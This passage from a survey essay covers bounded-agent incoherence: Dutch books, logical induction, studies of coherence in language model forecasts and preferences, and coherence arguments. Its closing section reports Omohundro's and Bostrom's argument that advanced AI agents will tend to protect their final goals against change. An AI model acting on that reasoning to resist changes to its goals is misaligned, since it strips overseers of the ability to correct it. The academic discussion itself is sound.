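This gives some protection, but NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many exploits are easy to find. For example, anyone can see that probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 for two incompatible claims add up to more than 1. Dragonevskiy points out that for any fixed k, a program can check in polynomial time whether a trader who combines bets on at most k claims could profit, but full protection requires a check for every k.

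Suppose the robot that believes exactly one of lifts 1 and 2 is working, exactly one of lifts 2 and 3, and exactly one of lifts 1 and 3 has a credence of 0.8 in each claim. A trader who bets on only two of the claims has no sure profit, because both could be true. But all three can't be true, so a trader who sells the robot a ticket on each for €0.80, which pays €1 if the claim is true, collects €2.40 and pays out at most €2.

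Other traders may have more computing power than the robot, but they may not need it to exploit the robot. A trader can multiply two large primes, show the robot the product, and ask it to bet on the last digit of the smaller prime. The robot might reasonably give a credence of 0.25 to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. The trader chose the primes, so they know the answer without factoring the product and can buy the winning ticket for €0.25.

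A trader may also find an exploit by luck. Someone who happens to swap batteries twice and comes out €2 ahead can repeat the trades without knowing why they worked. If the robot never learns from its losses, the trader can continue until the robot's budget is gone.

### How much an incoherent agent can lose

If every limited agent is somewhat incoherent, it is more useful to ask how much it can lose than whether it can be exploited. The euro amount is a poor measure, because a trader who sells ten times as many tickets wins ten times as much. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane therefore divide the sure loss by the amount that one side has to put up. On the bets about the lift, the robot puts up €1.20 and loses €0.20, a rate of 17%. The trader puts up €0.80, because it could lose €0.30 on one ticket and €0.50 on the other, so the same €0.20 is a profit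 of 25%. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they add a neutral viewpoint. One neutral option is to divide by the €2 that the two tickets would pay if both won, which gives a rate of 10%.

The 10% is also how far the robot must be willing to move each credence to make them all coherent, in this case from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. It also equals the €0.10 margin that protected the robot earlier. These three numbers are the same for any finite set of credences, so an agent that knew roughly how incoherent it was would also know how large a margin to keep.

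On this measure, however, an agent with a hundred incoherent pairs of credences is no worse than an agent with one, because the trader gets the best rate by putting the whole stake on the worst pair. If we limit the stake on each ticket instead of the total, the losses from all the pairs add up. Philosophers disagree about which kind of measure best captures an agent's overall incoherence. Staffel's *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares rates of sure loss with distances to the nearest coherent credences, and argues for one rate and a corresponding distance.

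These measures also apply to mathematics, where even a careful agent is incoherent. The definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, so by the laws of probability the agent's credence should be 0 or 1. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly choose 0.1 instead. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using rates of incoherence as a guide in such cases.

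### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weaken the standard itself. They accept that a trader who has calculated the digit can win some money from the agent. They ask only that no trader with limited computing power can go on winning for ever at limited risk. Their model works in days:

1. A theorem prover adds newly proved sentences to a list, which never shrinks.
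2. The agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The price is its credence, and a ticket on the sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true.
3. Each trader places orders. A trader is a program that works out how many tickets to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days.
4. To value a trader's tickets and cash, we consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that fits with what the theorem prover has proved so far. Each assignment gives a total.
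5. A trader exploits the agent if these totals, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but eventually exceed any amount we name.

A logical inductor is an agent that no such trader can exploit. An agent that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 is not one, because a trader can exploit it by buying one ticket every day. If the theorem prover takes 100 days to prove the sentence, the trader never has more than about $50 at risk, and after the proof it gains $0.50 a day forever.

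The one restriction on the traders is that their orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, some sentences would have no safe price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below $0.50, so a trader should buy it below $0.50 and sell it at $0.50 or more. A trader whose orders vary continuously can't switch from buying to selling without doing neither at some price in between, and the agent can choose that price.

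Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be a logical inductor by constructing one. Their agent simulates the traders itself, working through a list of all efficient trading programs and adding one each day. It gives each a budget, assigns less weight to those further down the list, and combines them into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader gains at most $1/2ⁿ on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be, so its total gain never exceeds $1. If any single trader could exploit the agent, the combined trader could too, so none can.

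Several kinds of coherence follow. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever, so every price must converge. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of $1 for every theorem and $0 for every contradiction, provided the axioms are consistent. The agent can also recognise a pattern long before the theorem prover confirms it. For example, if a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, the agent eventually learns to expect one of those outputs for each new input before anyone could finish running the program on it.

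On any particular day, however, the agent that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is incoherent. It has considered only finitely many sentences and prices all the others at 0. So some sentence and its negation are both priced at 0, and anyone who took a ticket on each would be sure of $1. The agent corrects such mistakes only once it takes into account a trader that profits from them.

The losses before then may be very large. In the proof, the limit on a trader's winnings doubles with each place down the list, so for the thousandth trader it is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need.

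Logical induction deals with contradictions that the agent has not yet noticed. If the theorem prover listed both a sentence and its negation, no assignment of "true" and "false" would fit the list, so a trader's tickets could not be valued from that day on. No trader would then count as exploiting the agent, whatever prices the agent set. The criterion therefore offers no guidance to an agent that accepts contradictory sentences as proved.

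### Learning to decline

A logical inductor has to trade at its prices, but most agents can refuse a bad offer. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead of prices. Its agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates what it will earn, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a promised reward.

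A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must also keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

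Suppose that in each round the robot can decline a trade and keep €0.50, or accept and end up with €0.40. One simple hypothesis is "decline, and you will have €0.50". This hypothesis is always correct, so the robot can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the robot must expect at least €0.50, and since it must not overestimate its earnings, it must also earn €0.50 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can easily identify an option with a guaranteed reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the limit.

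This holds however clever the trader is, because the robot only has to recognise that declining is safe. It doesn't need to understand the trick or have coherent beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their conditions would imply the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by auctioning control of its actions among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts for the action it recommends. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis can't bid more than it has, so one that keeps overestimating rewards soon loses its influence. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up without limit, so the agent never permanently stops testing any of them. The agent needs slightly more computing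 time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount isn't enough.

The guarantee covers only the average loss per round, so the robot could still lose €1 in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). It would lose €1,000 in a million rounds, although its average loss would approach zero. The theory also considers only the reward in the current round. A trader who paid the robot a little each day for spare parts it would need next month could leave it much worse off, even if both conditions held.

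### Tests of language model forecasters

Language models can now forecast elections, prices and other events, and researchers have measured how much a trader could win by betting against the models' probabilities. The bets are hypothetical, and the profit is only a measure of how inconsistent the probabilities are with one another. The probabilities also come from a model's answers, which may not reflect anything it believes.

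Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and the probability of "P and Q" should equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. Paleka and colleagues collected questions from forecasting websites, generated others from news articles, and used a model to write logically related versions. They then asked the forecaster each question separately. A set of answers failed if a trader could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 under the paper's rules. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation would yield 0.01, and the robot's 0.7 and 0.5 would yield about 0.04.

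OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the website questions and 52% of the news questions. It also failed more than half of the checks in which the second question only paraphrased the first.

Paleka and colleagues then compared inconsistency with error. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). The table gives the correlations across the forecasters they tested, leaving out those that did worse than answering 50% every time:

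| Measure that might predict forecasting error | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Failure on paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Failure on negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Inconsistency predicted error, but the ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than a knowledge test unrelated to consistency. Much of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The result for conditional probabilities is stronger, but it is the best of the ten and comes from a small number of forecasters.

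Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove the profit a trader could make from inconsistencies among them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Even a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass seven of the ten checks. Training for accuracy does seem to improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to predict outcomes also became more consistent on these checks, without being trained for consistency.

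Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest sure profit available from all of a model's answers together, instead of using separate checks. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, for 100 combinations of stock and date. Each time, they divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and "a small fall or a small rise" 0.8167. The last should equal the sum of the other two, 0.7833. A trader who bought equal amounts of tickets on the first two and sold the same amount on the last would gain about €0.011 for each €1 of tickets traded, whatever the return.

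The models differed about a hundredfold in coherence. The average sure profit was €0.002 per €1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and €0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. The accuracy figures are less certain than the coherence figures, because the outcomes may have been in some models' training data.

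In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that random variation explained little of its incoherence, since 95% of its answers were the same in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks made it less coherent. It did worse when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much worse when the user reported feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling of around 70%. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also exposed more incoherence. But the incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events at once. Similarly, people in Sommer and Lombrozo's experiments tended to correct contradictory answers when they saw them side by side. This may help explain why most models did very well on the consistency measures in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compare the possible outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000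 or above $220,000.

A user who asks one question at a time will not see this improvement unless the model considers the related questions on its own. Dragonevskiy tried training small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, directly for coherence. Before training, the typical sure profit was close to zero when all the questions had the same format. It averaged €0.02 to €0.15 per €1, depending on the model, between Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions. The largest model was nearly coherent about capital cities, but its median on comparisons of mountain heights was €0.43, out of the €0.50 maximum that a trader can win from two prices for one claim.

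Dragonevskiy then penalised a model with 1.5 billion parameters for the profit that the best possible trader could make against it. Its incoherence on negations almost disappeared, but two of the four runs produced useless models. Some gave every claim a credence near 0.5, and others gave extreme credences that were consistent with one another but only weakly related to the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy mostly solved this. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations was €0.0015, compared with €0.28 for models trained only on the task. Accuracy on facts was 85%, compared with 83%.

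The method was less reliable on the model with 7 billion parameters, which lost its factual accuracy in one run in four. Before training, that model was almost perfectly coherent within a single format, but this was partly because it was overconfident and almost certain of most of its answers. A model that is certain a false claim is true and its negation is false is safe from Dutch books, but it will lose money betting against anyone who knows the right answer.

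## From inconsistent beliefs to incoherent values

The robot that trades its blue battery for a red one and back has incoherent preferences about means, but its goal, a longer-lasting battery, never changes. Whether contradictory beliefs can also change an agent's goals depends on how the agent stores those goals.

### Three routes from belief to preference

Suppose the robot wants only to deliver medicine as early as possible. According to its log, the lift is faster than the ramp. According to the floor plan, the ramp is faster than the stairs, and according to a nurse, the stairs are faster than the lift. If the robot believes all three, it prefers the lift to the ramp, the ramp to the stairs, and the stairs to the lift. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) defines a rational choice as an option that the agent likes at least as much as every alternative. This robot has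 no rational choice, because for each route there is another that it prefers. It will still take some route, but which one may depend on the order in which it compares them.

If the robot instead estimated one arrival time for each route and took the earliest, its preferences could not be cyclic at any one moment, because numbers always form a ranking. But its preferences could still depend on how it made the estimates. Decision theory represents beliefs as probabilities and ends as utilities, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of p(S) · U(S) over the possible situations S. Suppose taking the lift has a utility of 10 if it works and 2 if it doesn't, and taking the stairs has a utility of 7 for certain. As before, the robot has a credence of 0.7 that the lift will work and 0.5 that it won't. If it uses the first credence, it calculates 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 for the lift and takes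 it. If it uses the second, it calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 from the same utilities and takes the stairs.

A contradiction does more damage if it concerns a concept that defines the agent's goal. Suppose the robot's designers award it a point for every urgent parcel it delivers within the hour. The robot believes that everything for a ward is urgent and that no routine order is urgent. Then it receives a routine order for a ward. Even if it knows what the parcel contains and how long each route takes, it may be unable to tell whether delivering it on time earns a point. The designers could instead award points for parcels with a red label. The robot would then always know its score, but the score might no longer reflect what the staff mean by "urgent".

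An agent may instead hold its values as beliefs about what is good, with no separate scoring rule. The robot might believe both that it should never wake a patient and that it should wake patients who are due antibiotics. If it reasons classically, even contradictions unrelated to its values can affect them. From contradictory beliefs about a door, it can derive that waking patients is good, with the same three-line argument that lets it derive that its battery is full. When it repairs a contradiction, it may give up a value instead of a belief about the building.

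| How the agent stores its values | Conflict about means | Conflict about the concept that defines the end | Conflict among the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed score for something it measures directly | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| A fixed score for something it has to classify | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Beliefs about what is good | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A separate utility function therefore protects an agent's ends, but not its choice of means, if no inference can rewrite the function and the agent can reliably recognise what it scores. In a fourth design, the agent learns its preferences from examples, one pair of options at a time. This can produce cyclic preferences even when the agent has no contradictory beliefs, because nothing in the design makes the separate comparisons consistent with one another.

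### A logic of attitudes

*Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2022) shows that contradictory beliefs and cyclic preferences are failings with the same structure. It puts all of an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and preferences into one set, the agent's constitution. A theory of rationality specifies which constitutions are rational. It might, for example, forbid desiring both p and not-p, require transitive preferences, and require the agent to intend whatever it believes to be obligatory.

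Three conditions on beliefs then extend to attitudes of every kind:

- A constitution is consistent if some rational constitution includes all of it, so the agent could become rational without giving anything up.
- It is complete if it includes some rational constitution, so the agent could become rational without adding anything.
- It is closed if it already contains every attitude that all the rational constitutions including it share.

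Most familiar conditions on preference belong to one of three types. A consistency requirement forbids holding certain attitudes together, such as preferences that form a cycle. A completeness requirement demands at least one of certain attitudes, such as a preference between two options or indifference between them. A closedness requirement demands that an agent with certain attitudes also hold another. Under transitivity, for example, an agent that prefers p to q and q to r must prefer p to r.

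Dietrich and colleagues prove that, for any theory on which at least one constitution is rational, a constitution is consistent if and only if it satisfies all of the theory's consistency requirements. Likewise, it is complete if and only if it satisfies all of the completeness requirements, and closed if and only if it satisfies all of the closedness requirements.

Suppose the robot prefers the lift to the ramp and the ramp to the stairs, but has not compared the lift with the stairs. If rationality requires complete and transitive preferences without cycles, the robot's attitudes are consistent, because it could meet these requirements by adding a preference for the lift over the stairs. Its attitudes are not closed, because transitivity already requires that preference, and they are not complete, because it has not compared every pair. If it then comes to prefer the stairs to the lift,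 its attitudes become inconsistent, and it can no longer make them rational by adding more.

Explosion also carries over from beliefs to values. An agent is committed to any attitude found in every rational constitution that includes the attitudes it already has. No rational constitution includes the robot's cycle, so every attitude meets this condition trivially. The robot is therefore committed to every belief, preference and intention, much as an agent with contradictory beliefs is committed to every sentence. As with beliefs, this commitment is harmful only if the robot acts on it.

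To show that contradictory beliefs produce incoherent preferences, the theory needs conditions that link the two kinds of attitude. The theorem alone does not imply this. Suppose the robot believes that it is obliged to wake a patient and also obliged not to. These beliefs need not contradict each other, since duties may conflict. But if the robot must intend whatever it believes to be obligatory, and may not intend both to do something and not to do it, then the two beliefs are inconsistent as attitudes. Without such links, an agent may have contradictory beliefs about the lift and still have consistent ends.

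A second theorem shows that reasoning can never make inconsistent attitudes consistent. Dietrich and colleagues adopt the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, in which an agent forms new attitudes from those it has and never removes any. Such reasoning can make an agent's attitudes closed without making them inconsistent, but adding attitudes to an inconsistent set leaves it inconsistent. The result depends on Broome's narrow definition, and Dietrich and colleagues mention a rival account by Daniel Drucker on which reasoning can also remove attitudes. For designers, the theorem means that a program that only draws conclusions will not get rid of its cyclic preferences. It also needs an operation that removes attitudes, as AGM contraction does for beliefs.

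### The dispute over coherence arguments

If incoherent preferences are costly, capable agents might lose them whatever the state of their beliefs. The usual argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent's preferences among gambles fit the maximisation of expected utility if they satisfy four axioms. They must be complete and transitive. They must be continuous, so that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. And they must satisfy Independence, under which mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which the agent prefers. The argument runs:

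1. An agent that violates these axioms will pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off by its own lights than another strategy it could have followed.
2. Capable agents avoid dominated strategies.
3. So capable agents behave as if they maximised expected utility.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the stronger claim that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose actions at all. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can pick any option that isn't worse than another, and even the robot with cyclic preferences ends up on some route.

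The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first premise in 2023, arguing that no theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility must pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms, so it doesn't establish what happens to agents that violate them.

Completeness is the axiom most in dispute. Suppose the robot has no preference between a fast, noisy route and a slow, quiet one, and still has none when the noisy route is made a minute slower. Then it wasn't indifferent between the original routes, because if it had been, the extra minute would have made it prefer the quiet one. Doyle observes that goals, as usually stated in AI programs, leave such gaps because they specify what is desirable but not which of two desirable things is better.

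A gap in the robot's preferences can lead to a loss. The robot might swap the fast, noisy route for the quiet one, then swap the quiet one for the slower version of the noisy route, and end up worse off than it started. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such a case to defend completeness. But the robot can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal rule by Sami Petersen that protects agents with incomplete preferences from every money pump. *Absolutist AI* (2023) concludes that such agents may pursue dominated strategies but need not. It adds that the corresponding arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps.

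Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that choices can be wasteful in combination even if neither is a mistake alone. Suppose that on Monday the robot takes five extra minutes to avoid waking one patient, and on Tuesday it wakes three patients to save four minutes. It has no preference between the options on either night. But the opposite choices would have taken four extra minutes instead of five, and woken one patient instead of three. A robot with a fixed exchange rate between minutes and sleep would never make both of the original choices. To avoid such waste, a robot with gaps in its preferences has to remember Monday's choice and choose on Tuesday as though it had an exchange rate. Its behaviour may then resemble that of a utility maximiser, but it doesn't need to settle the rate in advance, or for choices it never faces.

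Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause trouble with gambles. Philosophers often represent an agent with incomplete preferences by several utility functions, and say that it prefers one gamble to another only if every function gives the first a higher expected value. Suppose the noisy route scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, the quiet route scores 0 and 10, and a middle route scores 4 on both. Tossing a coin between the first two has an expected score of 5 on both, so the robot prefers the coin toss to the middle route. But however the coin lands, it gets a route that it does not prefer to the middle one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that an agent whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options must either violate Independence or sometimes prefer a gamble even though it prefers none of that gamble's outcomes to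 any outcome of the alternative. Such an agent therefore has to give up a principle that looks reasonable, though it need not lose money.

Even if the coherence argument succeeded, its conclusion might be largely uninformative. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if utilities apply to whole histories of actions. For example, a utility function could give the highest utility to swapping batteries back and forth until the money runs out. The conclusion becomes informative only if we restrict what the agent can care about, and it may then be too demanding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable method produces choices that satisfy the axioms. Limited agents can only approximate the axioms, just as they can only approximate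 consistent beliefs.

Training may also push an agent towards a utility function, regardless of what the theorems imply, but this depends on what the training rewards. *Absolutist AI* considers a system whose reward always falls if it takes too great a risk of killing someone, whatever else it achieves. Training would not push this system to trade that risk against other benefits.

Thornley's argument helps an agent with contradictory beliefs, but only with the contradictions it has noticed. A robot that notices its three sources disagree about the fastest route can stop ranking the lift against the stairs until it has better information. This replaces a cycle in its preferences with a gap, which it can manage by remembering what it has turned down.

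### Measurements of preference coherence in language models

Language models offer a way to test whether capability brings coherence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. Then they sampled groups of three outcomes and measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. Random choices would form one a quarter of the time. The rate fell steeply with capability, to below 1% in the largest models.

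Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function with random variation to each model's choices, and these functions predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

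Later studies replicated parts of this result with newer models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, start work on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured the first or the second position on the list. For professional tasks, it was only −0.25 after the same exclusion, too weak to distinguish from chance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, out of a maximum of 1, for economic choices.

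Coherent answers do not show that a model will work towards what it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Other models judged the work without knowing the prize. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. By contrast, urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

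A harder test is whether preferences carry over to slightly different options. If the robot prefers a five-minute route to some alternative, it should still prefer that route when it takes four minutes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and used a model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. On average, only 59.5% of the series passed this test, although the models ordered two versions of the same statement correctly 97% of the time when shown both together.

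Coherence did not rise steadily with size, but it improved when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models reasoned before answering:

| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, and most series rose overall. It can also be too easy, because a model that prefers every version of a statement to the alternative, or none of them, passes without distinguishing between the versions. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices also changed unusually little from one version to the next. Ajayi and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that greater capability guarantees coherence, but their pass rates are an imperfect measure of each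 model's coherence.

Averaging can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model judged six groups of cases in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice for every pair. Random choices would fit a single ranking in only about one set in 400, so the models were much more consistent than chance. But only eight sets fitted a ranking in which every preference had a probability of at least 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

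Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, the answers of four of the five models formed a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so their low rate of cycles may partly reflect the averaging. However, Wasson and colleagues read the models' answers before any reasoning, and reasoning might have made the answers more stable.

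An unstable ranking can still have structure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B would rather sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and the executive than an old woman, but would much rather sacrifice the old woman than the athlete. A single ranking with independent random errors could not explain the models' choices, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. A mixture of several coherent rankings often predicted them better. For the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to model Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required about five, although the method is less reliable with that many.

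Such a model resembles a fragmented agent, coherent within each part but not as a whole. The city and isotope questions have correct answers, yet the models were inconsistent about them in the same way as about whom to sacrifice. An incoherent choice therefore does not show whether beliefs or values are at fault. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) tries to separate the two by asking a model for its probabilities and estimating its utilities from its decisions. It then attributes the model's losses either to factual errors or to preferences that differ from the intended ones.

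Models give further conflicting answers when the type of question changes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's wishes. They asked how much the person would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room, and how much the price of one option would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, the two should be equally attractive when the second is $50 cheaper. The models' average answers did not fit any single set of dollar values, and the largest disagreements were between the two types of question. The models were judging another person's preferences, but a booking agent that relied on these judgments might choose a different flight depending on which question it asked. Dragonevskiy found a similar pattern in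 models' probabilities.

### Whether errors become more systematic

A capable system may fail because it consistently pursues the wrong end, or because its behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is the error of the average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around it:

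error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a robot that always goes to the same wrong ward, and 1 for a robot whose errors come entirely from wandering unpredictably.

The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared short and long attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

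The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions but somewhat less systematic on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, as though they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

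Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. If bias² and variance are both 0.20 in a small model, and 0.02 and 0.08 in a larger one, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though variance falls by more than half. The measure also requires a known correct answer, and the experiments involved little conflict between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate in capable models if the training objective is badly specified.

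Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Larger reasoning budgets also helped slightly in most models. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't repeat an action such as delivering a parcel and keep the typical result. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may correct their mistakes better during long tasks. The studies of preferences include later models, such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, but they measure whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, not whether its repeated attempts agree.

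### Whether models should be morally consistent

Most of these studies treat inconsistency as a defect. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues disagree in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that violating each kind is sometimes justified and desirable. In their view, a model should normally be consistent, but may be inconsistent for recognisable moral or contextual reasons if it makes those reasons transparent. They think benchmarks that reward consistency without qualification could do harm.

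Ajayi and colleagues defend the opposite view. To trust an agent, people need to predict what it will do in one situation from its choices in another. If its values don't fit together, testing it in some situations gives little assurance about the rest, even if every choice it made in the tests was acceptable. They think coherent values are probably necessary for trusting autonomous agents outside their training conditions.

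The two views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the robot wakes patients for antibiotics but not for vitamins. Its choices look inconsistent only to someone who describes both cases as "waking a patient to deliver something". If the robot explains the difference, people can predict what it will do with a painkiller better than if it followed a simple rule badly suited to hospitals. Requiring transparency therefore answers part of the worry about trust. The views do disagree about cases where reasons conflict and no principle settles the conflict. Stenseke and colleagues' position leaves more room for models to vary in those cases.

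The right amount of consistency may also depend on a model's job. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a system with many users may need to accommodate several moral rankings, whereas one that follows a protocol in a high-stakes setting may need to apply a single ranking every time. In either job, a model has no reason to change its verdict when only the order of the options changes.

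## Whether goals survive reflection and self-modification

An agent whose preferences fit together today may still have different ones next year. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will tend to prevent this unless their designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a version of the argument that applies to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake:

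1. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future.
2. So it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.
3. This is true of almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to protect their goals, whatever those goals are.

The argument doesn't cover subgoals. A robot on its way to the lift should change its plan when it learns that the lift is broken.

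Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change even its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or change its goals because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of its goals to save storage, if that part takes up a lot of space and is unlikely ever to matter.

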